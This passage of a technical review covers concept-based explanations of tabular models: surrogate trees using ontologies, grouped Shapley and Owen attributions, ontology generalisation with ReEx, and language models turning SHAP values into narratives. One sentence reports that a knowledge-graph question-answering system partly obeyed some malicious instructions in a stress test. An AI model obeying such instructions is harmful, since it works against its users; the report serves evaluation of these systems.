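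The example trees show what the labels can add. Eight of the nine columns in the top three nodes of the plain Trepan tree concern the labour market. One branch tests growth in civilian employment, and another tests growth in the number of employees outside farming. A reader could take these for two separate reasons, but the correlation version puts both columns in the same group. Concept Tree also lists the columns inside each node, so a broad label doesn't hide them. An economic expert's judgement was the only test of whether the trees were easier to understand.

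Every column belongs to a group, so Concept Tree does not automatically discard columns missing from an ontology. RISK_IX, for example, could have its own group. But the method can use each concept only once on any path through the tree.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with good income, and also approves applicants with poor income if they have good savings and no missed payments. Concept Tree tests income first because it has the highest gain. This rules out testing any other "finances" feature lower in the tree, so for applicants with poor income it can test payment record but not savings. Whatever it predicts for those with no missed payments will be wrong for one of the eight possible applicants, and savings will not appear in the tree at all.

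The same restriction probably explains the weak 1-of-1 results on FRED-MD. When each node tests a single column, choosing the best column in every concept and then the best concept gives the same column as choosing the best one overall, so the main remaining difference between the methods, apart from random sampling, is the ban on reusing a concept. Fidelity was 9 points lower than Trepan's with the eight expert groups but only 3 points lower with the correlation groups, which are probably smaller, so the ban removes fewer columns at each step. The standard deviations are too large to be sure. The paper calls the restriction "probably too severe", and a developer could relax it by allowing a concept to appear twice.

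### Newer ways of building trees

Neither method seems to have a direct successor from 2025 or 2026. None of the 12 methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared uses an ontology or taxonomy. Recent research has instead focused on fidelity guarantees, reasoning with finished trees, and trees built by language models.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, offer a guarantee without an ontology. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least $1-\delta$, the tree's fidelity is at least $1-\varepsilon$ on new cases drawn in the same way as the sample. In the classic version of this theory, the tree must match the model on the whole sample, and the sample must contain at least

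$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |\mathcal{H}| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

cases, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of trees the method could produce. With a million possible trees and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, 337 cases are enough. Ozaki and colleagues extend the theory to trees that get a limited number of sample cases wrong, and use it to look for occupational gender bias in language models.

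Combining this guarantee with Trepan Reloaded would be difficult. The theory assumes that at least one possible tree matches the model exactly. If a network uses credit history and the ontology excludes it, there may be no such tree. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the tree's outputs. In the permanent-job example, a larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 93% fidelity without revealing that the network uses credit history.

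REASONX, the tool for querying trees under constraints, uses knowledge after the tree is built. State and colleagues take the tree as given, so a user's constraints can narrow the answers but cannot add a column the tree lacks. Someone could load a tree from Trepan Reloaded into REASONX, but the answers about loans would still omit credit history.

Language models can provide domain knowledge without a formal ontology. In *Talking Trees* (2025), language-model agents build decision trees from the data, column descriptions and informal domain knowledge. Experts can influence the result in ordinary language, for example by asking for more attention to fairness. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), a language model writes separate rules and a statistical procedure arranges them into a tree.

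Both methods produce trees that predict the true outcomes. A developer could turn them into surrogate methods by replacing those outcomes with the outputs of the model to be explained. This would avoid writing an ontology, but the tree might reflect what people usually write about lending instead of what the network does. For example, a language model may generate rules about income even when the network's decisions depend on postcode. *From Prompts to Trees* warns that its trees inherit the language model's biases and may be inaccurate on subjects on which the language model is weak.

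None of these sources of knowledge can reveal an unexpected or spurious concept that the model uses. Karolczak and Stefanowski point out this limit in a method whose users define each concept by giving examples, since people can only define concepts they have thought of. Concept Tree's correlation groups don't solve this problem, because correlated columns are not necessarily the ones that the model combines.

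## Calculating the importance of groups of columns

A surrogate tree can show which concepts a model seems to use, but not how much each one contributed to a particular score. Attributions can show this if the developer calculates them for whole concepts instead of single columns. Three common methods for doing so attribute either two thirds or half of an approval to finances in the three-column loan model.

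### Adding, groupShapley and the Owen value

The simplest way is to calculate a Shapley value $\phi_i$ for each column and add up the values under each concept. If $G$ is the group of columns under one concept, its attribution is

$$\text{Sum}(G) = \sum_{i \in G} \phi_i$$

In the loan model every column gets 1/3, so finances (income and savings) get 2/3 and payment record gets 1/3.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each concept as a single player, whose columns switch on and off together. If there are $m$ concepts, $T$ is any set of concepts other than $G$, and $Q_T$ is all the columns under the concepts in $T$, then

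$$\Phi_G = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T \cup G) - v(Q_T)\bigr]$$

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with concepts in place of columns. Switching on finances first leaves the loan score at 0, while switching it on after payment record raises the score from 0 to 1. The average contribution of finances is therefore 1/2, and payment record gets 1/2 for the same reason. Income and savings do not get separate values.

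The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen published in 1977, divides the credit among concepts and then among the columns within each one. For a column $i$ in group $G$,

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T} \sum_{K \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup K)\bigr]$$

Here $K$ is the set of columns from the same group that are already on. For income, payment record and savings can each be on or off, which makes four combinations with a weight of 1/4 each. Income raises the score only when both are on, so it gets 1/4. As *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) points out, the Owen values within a group always add up to the group's Shapley value.

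| Method | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Finances | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| groupShapley | – | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Why the totals agree and the shares differ

Each method averages over orders of switching on columns or groups of columns, but the methods differ in which orders they allow. Every order starts from the refused comparison applicant, who scores 0, and ends at the approved applicant, who scores 1, so the shares add up to 1.

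| Order | Column that raises the score | Allowed by the Owen value? |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, missed payments | Missed payments | Yes |
| Savings, income, missed payments | Missed payments | Yes |
| Missed payments, income, savings | Savings | Yes |
| Missed payments, savings, income | Income | Yes |
| Income, missed payments, savings | Savings | No |
| Savings, missed payments, income | Income | No |

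Separate Shapley values use all six orders. The Owen value keeps the columns of a concept together, so it excludes the two orders in which missed payments come between income and savings. groupShapley uses only two orders, with either finances or payment record first.

Adding the columns' individual values therefore shows how much credit a concept's columns collect when they act separately, while groupShapley shows what the concept contributes as a unit. The Owen value divides the unit's contribution among its columns. All three are valid but easy to misread. For example, income and missed payments have the same role in the loan model, yet their Owen values are 1/4 and 1/2. This does not mean that the model relies twice as much on missed payments as on income. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, note that the Owen value breaks the symmetry rule, under which columns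 with identical roles get identical credit.

Jullum and colleagues prove that adding and groupShapley give the same result if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per concept, and columns under different concepts are independent. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) analyses the difference in terms of interactions, which are effects that depend on several columns at once. Adding divides an interaction equally among its columns, and groupShapley divides it equally among the concepts involved. The loan model is a single interaction of three columns, two of them under finances, so finances get 2/3 with adding and 1/2 with groupShapley. If an interaction involves only two columns, each under a different concept, both methods give each concept half.

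Even without interactions, correlation between columns can make the two methods give different results if they use conditional Shapley values. In simulations with linear models of ten columns, Jullum and colleagues found that the difference grew as they raised the correlation from 0 to 0.9.

### How the taxonomy changes the result

A developer could reasonably group savings with missed payments under a concept such as "financial habits". This would change most of the numbers, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

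| Grouping | Adding | groupShapley | Owen value: income / savings / missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings; missed payments | 2/3; 1/3 | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/4 / 1/4 / 1/2 |
| Income; savings and missed payments | 1/3; 2/3 | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2 / 1/4 / 1/4 |
| Each column separate | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 / 1/3 / 1/3 |

Income's Owen value rises from 1/4 to 1/2 because savings moved to another concept. Naudot and colleagues explain that a new grouping defines a new game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. A bank that reorganises its taxonomy between two annual reports therefore can't tell from these scores whether its model now relies more on finances.

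With either method, a bank can make finances look less important without changing any decisions. Adding the columns' values is sensitive to how many columns hold a fact, and groupShapley is sensitive to how many concepts there are. Suppose the bank splits missed payments into two columns, one for this year and one for earlier years, and the model still requires both to be clean. Each of the four columns now gets 1/4, so the total for finances falls from 2/3 to 1/2, while groupShapley still gives finances 1/2. If the bank also makes "recent payments" and "older payments" separate concepts, groupShapley gives finances only 1/3, while adding still gives 1/2.

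*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) shows the first problem in credit scoring. One table counts payments less than three months late and payments more than three months late. Another gives the same information by counting all late payments and those more than three months late. Late payments get a total of about 1/2 with the first table and 2/3 with the second, while groupShapley gives 1/2 with both. Switching on the second table's columns separately can also produce a client with 40 seriously late payments but no late payments in total. Switching them on together avoids that impossible row. Putting all the one-hot columns for occupation in one group would also avoid the person with two occupations, but impossible combinations of columns from different groups can still occur.

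The sum of the individual columns' attributions can even move in the wrong direction. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a client has three payments that are less than three months late and three that are more. The attributions for late payments add up to 1.25, while another column lowers the score. If the three less serious payments also become more than three months late, the sum falls to 1.00, so the late payments look less important although the record is worse. groupShapley gives about 1.00 in both cases. With a fixed comparison case, its attribution for a group can't fall when a column in the group changes in a way that always raises the model's score.

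The same thing happened on Give Me Some Credit, a table of real borrowers with ten explanatory columns. For one borrower with nine late payments, the column with the largest attribution was card balance relative to credit limit, but the group with the largest attribution was late payments, which was spread over three columns. The researchers then changed one of those payments to be a month more overdue. The group's summed Shapley values fell, while its summed Owen values did not. This is a good reason to prefer groupShapley or the Owen value when several columns clearly record the same thing, but it doesn't help someone decide whether existing debt belongs under finances or payment record.

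*Shapley Sets* (2023) groups columns by how the model combines them instead of using the taxonomy. Columns that interact go into the same set, and each set gets one attribution. All three loan columns interact, so they would form a single set with an attribution of 1. This describes the model correctly, but an applicant couldn't use it to compare finances with payment record.

Both groupShapley and the Owen value require every column to belong to exactly one group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) adds attributions when concepts overlap by putting any uncovered columns in a residual group and rescaling all the groups to give the correct total. If existing debt counts twice in the ten-column loan table, rescaling corrects the total but also lowers RISK_IX from 0.20 to about 0.19, even though that column counts only once.

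### groupShapley in use

Treating concepts as players greatly reduces the calculation. With 50 columns, exact Shapley values require the model's score for every possible set of columns, about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ sets. Five groups require only 32 sets, a reduction that Jullum and colleagues put at a factor of $2^{45}$, or more than $10^{13}$. The Owen value requires about 82,000 sets for five groups of ten columns. In practice the reduction from grouping is smaller, because SHAP software usually estimates values from a sample of sets, with some loss of accuracy. Adding column values does not reduce the calculation, since every column's value is needed first. Developers can calculate group values with *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, by supplying a named list of groups.

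Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, tried the method on three kinds of data.

| Data | Original inputs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance claims, 10,302 records | 23 columns | Personal information, track record, car information |
| Bowel disease, 127 patients | 22,283 genes | 23 published gene sets |
| Mortgage default, 20,989 bank customers | Daily account balances | Four quarters of the year |

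The insurance explanations are easy to follow. For a father with ten points on his driving record and a recently revoked licence, track record raised the predicted risk of a claim the most. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk, while track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it.

A ready-made grouping can leave out many columns. In the gene example, the 50 published gene sets covered only 6,965 of the 22,283 genes, or 31%. The researchers removed the other genes before training, so the model couldn't rely on them. If they had removed those genes only from the explanation, it might have missed much of what the model used. The trained model used 45 genes from 23 of the sets. Because 23 groups can form more than eight million combinations, the researchers sampled 5,000.

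The model had learned only to separate sick patients from healthy ones, but the attributions for one gene set, related to inflammation, also differed between patients with Crohn's disease and those with ulcerative colitis. The researchers found medical studies that supported some of the differences between patient groups, but not others. This support makes the explanations more plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

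For mortgages, the groups were periods of time instead of concepts. For one customer with a high predicted risk, the attributions were larger for the last two quarters, when the balance fell steadily, than for early in the year, even though the sharp change in the balance then might look like the reason for the prediction.

Jullum and colleagues describe all three examples as illustrations only. They did not test whether users understood the explanations better, and they did not compare the explanations with the effects of changing the models' inputs.

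### When columns under one concept cancel

Another driver in the insurance example was a 50-year-old woman with a PhD, no children at home and a 42-mile drive to work. Her personal information lowered her predicted risk, even though the researchers had cited a 27-mile commute as one reason why personal information raised someone else's. Her longer commute may well have raised her predicted risk too, but a single number for all her personal information can't show that.

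Adding up the contributions of a concept's columns can make an important concept look irrelevant, because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a loan applicant's high income adds 0.30 to the score and their existing debt subtracts 0.28. Both columns belong under finances, so that concept gets 0.02. Another applicant might get the same 0.02 from two columns that hardly affect the score.

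| | Columns | Net total | Absolute total | Positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opposing effects | +0.30, −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.58 | +0.30 / −0.28 |
| Weak effects | +0.01, +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | +0.02 / 0 |

If the first applicant were told only that finances contributed 0.02, they would have no reason to think that paying off debt could matter. Adding up absolute values distinguishes the two cases. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) uses absolute SHAP values to compare the size of contributions, not their direction. But absolute totals no longer add up to the difference in score, and they grow with the number of columns. Twenty columns with errors of 0.01 each would give a concept a total of 0.20.

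Reporting positive and negative totals separately keeps the direction. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) used a similar separation inside neural networks to reduce cancellation. An applicant who wants to act on the explanation would find it even more useful to open the concept and see each column's contribution. With groupShapley, this requires also calculating Owen values or separate Shapley values, because groupShapley gives only one number for the whole group.

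A group's average importance over many applicants depends on the order of the calculation. The 0.15 for finances in the ten-column loan table is the sum of each column's average absolute attribution. If the developer instead added the columns' attributions for each applicant and then averaged the absolute totals, the result could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15, depending on how often the attributions cancelled out. A report should specify which calculation the developer used.

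Looking at the individual columns in a group does not reveal every kind of cancellation. For example, a fraud model might flag a payment if either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not if both are. A payment where both are foreign scores 0, the same as the baseline payment where neither is. Whichever column changes first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so each column's average contribution is 0. The net and absolute totals are therefore both 0, although the model uses only these two columns. Naudot and colleagues give a similar case with three columns. Changing one input and running the model again would reveal the effect.

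### Hierarchies with several levels and O-Shap

Many taxonomies have more than one layer of concepts. For instance, finances and employment might both belong under "ability to pay". *ShapBPT* (2026), a method for images, handles such cases with a recursive version of the Owen value, which divides the credit among the broadest groups, then among the groups inside each, and so on down to the individual inputs. The same calculation would work for a table.

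Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that Owen values can mislead unless the hierarchy is consistent with the model. Their condition, the positive T-property, requires that if the model classifies a small part of an image as belonging to a category, it also classifies any larger part containing it as belonging to that category. For example, if the model classifies a region as a dog because it contains a dog's face, it should still do so when the method adds the rest of the body.

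This condition does not work well for taxonomies of columns. In a lending table, it would require finances as a whole to be enough for approval whenever good savings alone are enough. But the model might approve an applicant based on good savings alone and refuse once it also has the applicant's heavy debt. The taxonomy would then violate the condition, although savings and debt both clearly belong under finances. For the three-column loan model, every taxonomy satisfies the condition because the model approves only when it has all three columns. The condition therefore cannot determine whether income's Owen value should be 1/4 or 1/2.

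O-Shap builds its own hierarchy from an image. It finds edges, divides the image into regions and repeatedly merges neighbouring regions that get similar scores from the model. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting hierarchy meets their condition, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is roughly the average of its parts' scores, which is not true of every model. In the fraud example, a foreign card and a foreign address each score 1 alone, so O-Shap would tend to merge them, but together they score 0.

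The evidence for tables is thin. Zhou and colleagues used the Adult census table, which has 48,842 people and 14 columns, and compared the correlations between columns with the correlations between their attributions. In their plots, O-Shap's attributions reproduced the correlations between columns better than SHAP's did. They gave no numerical score and did not explain how they grouped the columns, which have no edges or neighbouring regions.

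An explanation that matches the data more closely is also not necessarily more faithful to the model. In Janzing and colleagues' example of two identical columns, an explanation would score worse on O-Shap's test for giving 0 to the column the model ignores.

The image results are more detailed but mixed. On ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs in 50 categories, O-Shap's highlighted areas overlapped better with the marked objects than SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). SHAP scored higher on a measure based on boxes around the objects (0.61 against 0.47). These scores compare explanations with where people see the object, so they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. They also provide no evidence about a taxonomy of loan or medical columns.

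### Choosing a method and disclosing the grouping

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much credit did these columns get in an existing SHAP explanation? | Add the Shapley values | Splitting a fact into more columns can change the total |
| How much does each concept contribute as a unit? | groupShapley | Splitting or merging concepts changes the result |
| How do the columns share their concept's contribution? | Owen value | Columns with the same role can get different values |
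| Does a concept contain opposing effects? | Separate column values, with positive and negative totals | Effects can still cancel within a single column's average |
| What would happen if the applicant's finances changed? | Change those columns and run the model again | The changed row may be unrealistic |

Changing inputs belongs in the table because none of the three grouping methods reliably predicts the effect of a change. Naudot and colleagues show that only one of the measures they compare is guaranteed to match the effect of removing a concept, and that measure is the drop in score when the concept is removed. In the loan model, removing either finances or payment record lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each concept gets an importance of 1. These values add up to 2, so they are not shares of the score, but they correctly show that the approval depends on both concepts.

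The developer should choose the grouping before seeing the attributions. Otherwise they could too easily pick the taxonomy that makes the model look best. Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping columns by meaning instead of by correlation, because readers can learn little from groups without a practical meaning. They also suggest keeping a column of particular interest on its own, such as postcode for a lender.

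Readers need the taxonomy's version, any unmapped columns, and the list of columns under each concept. They also need to know which method produced the numbers, what case it compared against, how it filled in unknown columns, and whether the totals are net or absolute. For the loan model, a short disclosure could read: "Finances and payment record each have an importance of 0.50, compared with an applicant who has poor income, poor savings and missed payments. The method treated income and savings as one unit. Adding their separate values would give finances 0.67."

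## Translating a finished explanation into broader concepts or plain language

Attributions for groups of columns require a new calculation, but reinterpreting an explainer's existing output takes less work. A program can replace columns with broader terms from an ontology, or a language model can describe the attributions in words. Neither step runs the tabular model again, so a translation can misrepresent it without anyone noticing.

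### Climbing an ontology

Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021), in *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*, introduced ReEx (Reasoning with Explanations), which turns lists of important columns into ontology terms. It takes five steps:

1. Train the model and calculate SHAP values for cases outside the training data.
2. For each class the model can predict, average every column's SHAP values over the cases that the model classified correctly.
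3. Keep the columns with the highest averages, at least 10 per class in the experiments.
4. Replace each column with the ontology terms linked to it.
5. Replace those terms with broader ones, as long as the broader terms stay sufficiently specific to the class.

The experiments averaged absolute SHAP values, which hide the direction of each column's effect. They also averaged only over correctly classified cases, so they left out the model's mistakes, which matter most to someone contesting a decision.

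ReEx has two algorithms for the last step. Selective Staircase moves every term up one level at a time. It accepts a broader term only if the share of the other classes' starting terms that lie beneath it is no higher than a threshold. Ancestry picks pairs of terms from the same class at random and replaces each pair with its lowest common ancestor, the most specific term above both. It accepts the ancestor if

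$$\frac{\text{share}}{\text{depth} \times \text{weight}} < \frac{1}{2}$$

where the share is the same as before, the depth is the number of steps up from the nearer of the two terms, and the user sets the weight.

A toy graph shows the difference. Term 0 is at the top, with terms 1, 2 and 3 below it. Term 4 is under 1, terms 5 and 6 are under 2, and term 8 is under 3. The important columns for a "green" class lead to term 4, and those for a "red" class lead to terms 5, 6 and 8.

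| | Green class | Red class |
|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | 4 | 5, 6, 8 |
| Selective Staircase, threshold 0 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Ancestry, weight close to 0 | 4 | 2, 8 or 5, 6, 8 |

Selective Staircase stops after one step because the next term up is 0, which has terms from both classes beneath it. Ancestry leaves term 4 unchanged because it has no partner. It merges 5 and 6 into 2 if it pairs them, but pairing either with 8 leads to 0, which it rejects. If every partner is equally likely, it fails to pair 5 with 6 in a quarter of runs, and the red class keeps its three original terms. Ancestry can therefore produce two different explanations from the same model and data.

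The rule about other classes would work poorly for a lending model with only two classes. Missed payments matter for both approvals and refusals, so with absolute values both classes would start from nearly the same terms. Any broader term would then cover terms from the other class, so with a strict threshold ReEx could hardly generalise.

### A score that rewards empty terms

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues tested ReEx on nine gene-expression datasets. Each had 32 to 801 samples, 661 to 20,531 genes, and three to five classes, such as cancer subtypes. The Gene Ontology supplied 44,700 terms and 91,526 links between them. An existing mapping connected 19,412 genes to an average of 14.82 terms each.

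To measure how far ReEx had generalised, the researchers defined a score called GenQ. If $p(t)$ is the share of genes to which term $t$ applies, $T$ is the set of terms in the explanation and $n$ is the number of terms in the ontology, the score is approximately

$$\text{GenQ}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{-\log p(t)}{\log n}$$

With 44,700 terms in the ontology, a term that applies to 1% of genes scores 0.57 and one that applies to 10% scores 0.78. A term that applies to every gene scores the maximum of 1, although it explains nothing. In a loan table, "finances" would score higher than "existing debt", and "fact about the applicant" would score higher than either.

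The rule about other classes is meant to keep terms from becoming too general to be informative, but it has no effect when Ancestry's weight is 3, the largest value tested. The share can't exceed 1, so the left side of the inequality is at most 1/3 for any ancestor at least one step up. In the toy graph, Ancestry could then merge 5 and 8 into 0, which describes both classes equally well.

The researchers presented most of their results as graphs, averaged over about 500 configurations with three types of model. Both algorithms clearly reduced the number of terms. Ancestry consistently scored higher than the direct mapping from genes to terms, and its score rose as the rule became looser, as expected of a score that rewards breadth. Selective Staircase was less consistent, as a looser threshold made it climb further but could lower its score. This is possibly because ReEx also follows links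 such as "regulates", which do not always lead to a broader term. It also follows "negatively regulates", so a gene that suppresses a process can end up under the same term as one that promotes it.

The paper does not test whether the models rely on the resulting terms or whether people understand them. The researchers write that a domain expert could verify an explanation within seconds, but they do not report any expert doing so. One of their examples suggests that it might take longer. For a breast-cancer dataset, the terms for one subtype include the perception of smell. The model may well have used a gene involved in smell, but a gene has about 15 terms on average, and most of them may have nothing to do with why the gene helps the model. Another term, "protein homodimerization activity", appears for both subtypes in the example, so it does not help a reader tell them apart.

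### Retrieving facts from a knowledge graph

Even a well-chosen ontology term can be too technical for many readers. A language model can write plainer sentences from facts in a knowledge graph. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, Thomas Bayer and colleagues do this for a manufacturing robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Several models predict whether a placement will succeed. The graph extends ML-Schema, an ontology for describing machine-learning work, and contains the tasks, datasets, models and hardware, and explanations such as Shapley values.

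Suppose a user asks which tasks a dataset from September 2024 influences. The language model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, searches in three steps:

1. It reads the graph's list of classes and picks the relevant one, "Dataset".
2. It finds the matching entry, the September 2024 dataset.
3. It follows links from that entry, one round at a time, until it has enough information or finds nothing new.

Here it finds which models were trained on the dataset and what task they perform, then answers that the dataset influences only screw placement. The language model never writes database queries, a step that Bayer and colleagues consider a further source of error.

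They evaluated 33 questions, some from a published list of questions that users ask about AI and some more complex ones of their own. Twenty people with professional experience in AI then rated eight answers meant for a developer and eight meant for a factory worker. They gave both sets middling to high ratings for helpfulness and understandability. Their opinions varied more on the worker's answers, and their ratings of the length of those answers fell as the questions became more complex. The researchers had checked the facts in advance, so the ratings concern only the presentation. The ratings are also weak evidence of how factory workers would judge the answers, because AI professionals rated both sets. The study did not compare the answers with an ordinary SHAP chart or with those of a language model that had no graph.

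A stress test of 24 questions found more problems. The system corrected most false premises, rejected questions that were clearly about other subjects, and combined facts about several tasks and models when the graph contained them. But it guessed what ambiguous questions meant instead of asking, gave guidance for actions it could not perform, and partly obeyed some malicious instructions. When asked which task was easier, it chose screw picking over screw placement, partly because the graph linked no models to screw picking. The system cited the graph but treated a missing link as evidence, even though most knowledge graphs are incomplete.

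*Semantically Describing Predictive Models for Interpretable Insights into Lung Cancer Relapse* (Chudasama, Purohit and colleagues, 2024) presents SemDesLC, which uses a knowledge graph to explain predictions of lung-cancer relapse. It stores LIME and SHAP results in the graph and describes them in plain language, together with facts such as the patient's age and cancer stage. It also searches the graph for general rules, such as one that patients in stage IIIC usually test positive for the biomarker PDL1. Even if that rule is true of the patients, it doesn't show that the model uses the biomarker. The evidence on comprehensibility is slight, since the data describe 1,242 synthetic patients and only three end users gave feedback, though they were highly satisfied.

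### Separating a better model from a better explanation

Some systems add knowledge to both the model and its explanation, which makes it hard to tell what each change achieved. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with acute heart failure and uses the medical terminology SNOMED CT in both the model and the explanation.

They first trained four types of model on 18 clinical columns, such as age and heart rate. They then added 32 numbers that summarise the position of the patient's medical codes in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, and finally added counts of the broad categories those codes belong to. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

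| Model | 18 columns | With the 32 numbers | With category counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Some patients appeared in both the training and validation data. Removing this overlap lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.06, but the models with SNOMED CT still performed better than those without it. Adding SNOMED CT improved the models themselves but did not help explain the old ones. The new models may be harder to explain, because none of the 32 numbers has a clinical meaning of its own. The researchers merge these numbers into a single "latent" factor, which they say helps prediction but does not make the narrative clearer.

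After the SHAP values are calculated, a language model receives them along with the patient's data, SNOMED CT terms, a list of clinical thresholds and the patient's notes, and writes a narrative. A second language model scored these narratives 0.85 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.50 for SHAP output converted into text. No clinicians took part, but the researchers plan a study with them.

The narratives did less well on other measures. They mentioned columns that accounted for 76% of the attribution among the top columns considered, but gave the correct name, value and direction together for only 61% of the required items.

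One example paragraph mentions the patient's kidney function and oxygen level, then adds that the patient is vomiting blood and has cancer. Neither vomiting blood nor cancer is among the 18 clinical columns. The cancer might have reached the model through the medical codes, but the paragraph doesn't make this clear. The language model's instructions forbade any mention of SHAP or attributions, so a doctor reading the paragraph can't tell which facts affected the predicted risk. In some runs, a smaller language model reported that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed neither drug.

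### Scoring each stage separately

In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) score each stage of a system that answers typed questions about diabetes predictions. A single quality score can hide where an explanation goes wrong. The system relies on an ontology, described in *Explanation Ontology*, that covers fifteen types of explanation and the kinds of question they address. The system supports five of these types.

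| Stage | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | A language model converts the question into logic and chooses a type of explanation | F1 score of 59% for the logic; it recognised none of the five test questions that needed a contrastive explanation |
| Delegate | The system runs a suitable explainer | Faithfulness of 0.71 for SHAP; fidelity of 0.31 for extracted rules |
| Synthesis | A language model writes the answer | Relevance 66%, use of context 67%, faithfulness 25% |

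The 70% faithfulness reported in the work's summary is the figure for SHAP. The text that users read scored only 25% on a different measure, faithfulness to the material given to the language model.

One published answer to a question about a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18 describes two rules as based on age and BMI, but neither rule uses age. One predicts no diabetes when BMI is at most 32.25, and the other predicts diabetes when it is above 37.05. The answer omits both that the first rule applies to this man and that the data describe only women.

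In a study with 20 students and researchers who work with AI, more than 90% of ratings for each type of explanation were neutral or better. But when asked whether they liked using the system for decision-making, only a third gave a neutral or better answer.

### What language models change

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) measured how accurately language models translate SHAP values. The study used 100 people who had received an unfavourable decision from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. Five language models each wrote an explanation for every person, using the person's data and the three columns with the largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the stated values, directions and order of importance, and the researchers compared these with the originals.

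| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the text cited a fact that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in employees' favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 explanations. This level of experience was more common among women, so only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, received an explanation with the right direction for the most important column. Hiding an employee's sex from the language model would not correct this, because the error comes from the experience column.

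Language models also generated false reasons. For a third of the students, all three top columns lowered the predicted risk of failing, yet the school's hypothetical policy assigned them to remedial classes. Two of the language models presented favorable facts as unfavorable, for instance by telling students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. The texts could have correctly explained that the policy applied to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. Some also gave a student's poor health as a reason, although the instructions stated that the predictive model had not used it.

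Better instructions can prevent some errors. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) lets the developer supply readable column names, descriptions and background information, and doesn't need an ontology. ChatGPT had sometimes confused two symbols in SHAP charts, $E[f(X)]$ for the average prediction and $f(x)$ for the prediction being explained, so the software defines both before asking for an explanation. It also tells the language model that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

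The resulting text still includes information that doesn't come from the model. For a patient with a high level of the liver enzyme GGT, it suggests alcohol as a possible cause, but the data contain only laboratory results, age and sex. Five lay participants rated the understandability of SHAP charts at 1.55 out of 5 on average. Adding an ordinary ChatGPT explanation raised this to 2.64, and using ContextualSHAP raised it to 3.28. Two doctors rated the same three versions at 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2 on average. These figures are tentative because there were only seven participants, but most of the improvement came from adding any text at all.

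### Checking the text against the attributions

A program can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the explanation. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second language model extracts the order, direction and value given for each column, for comparison with the SHAP table. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, send the errors back to the language model that writes the text. One text about a student gave the wrong value for how often the student went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two columns. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest version of the method, three rounds reduced the number of texts with reported errors from 30 to 3 out of 100.

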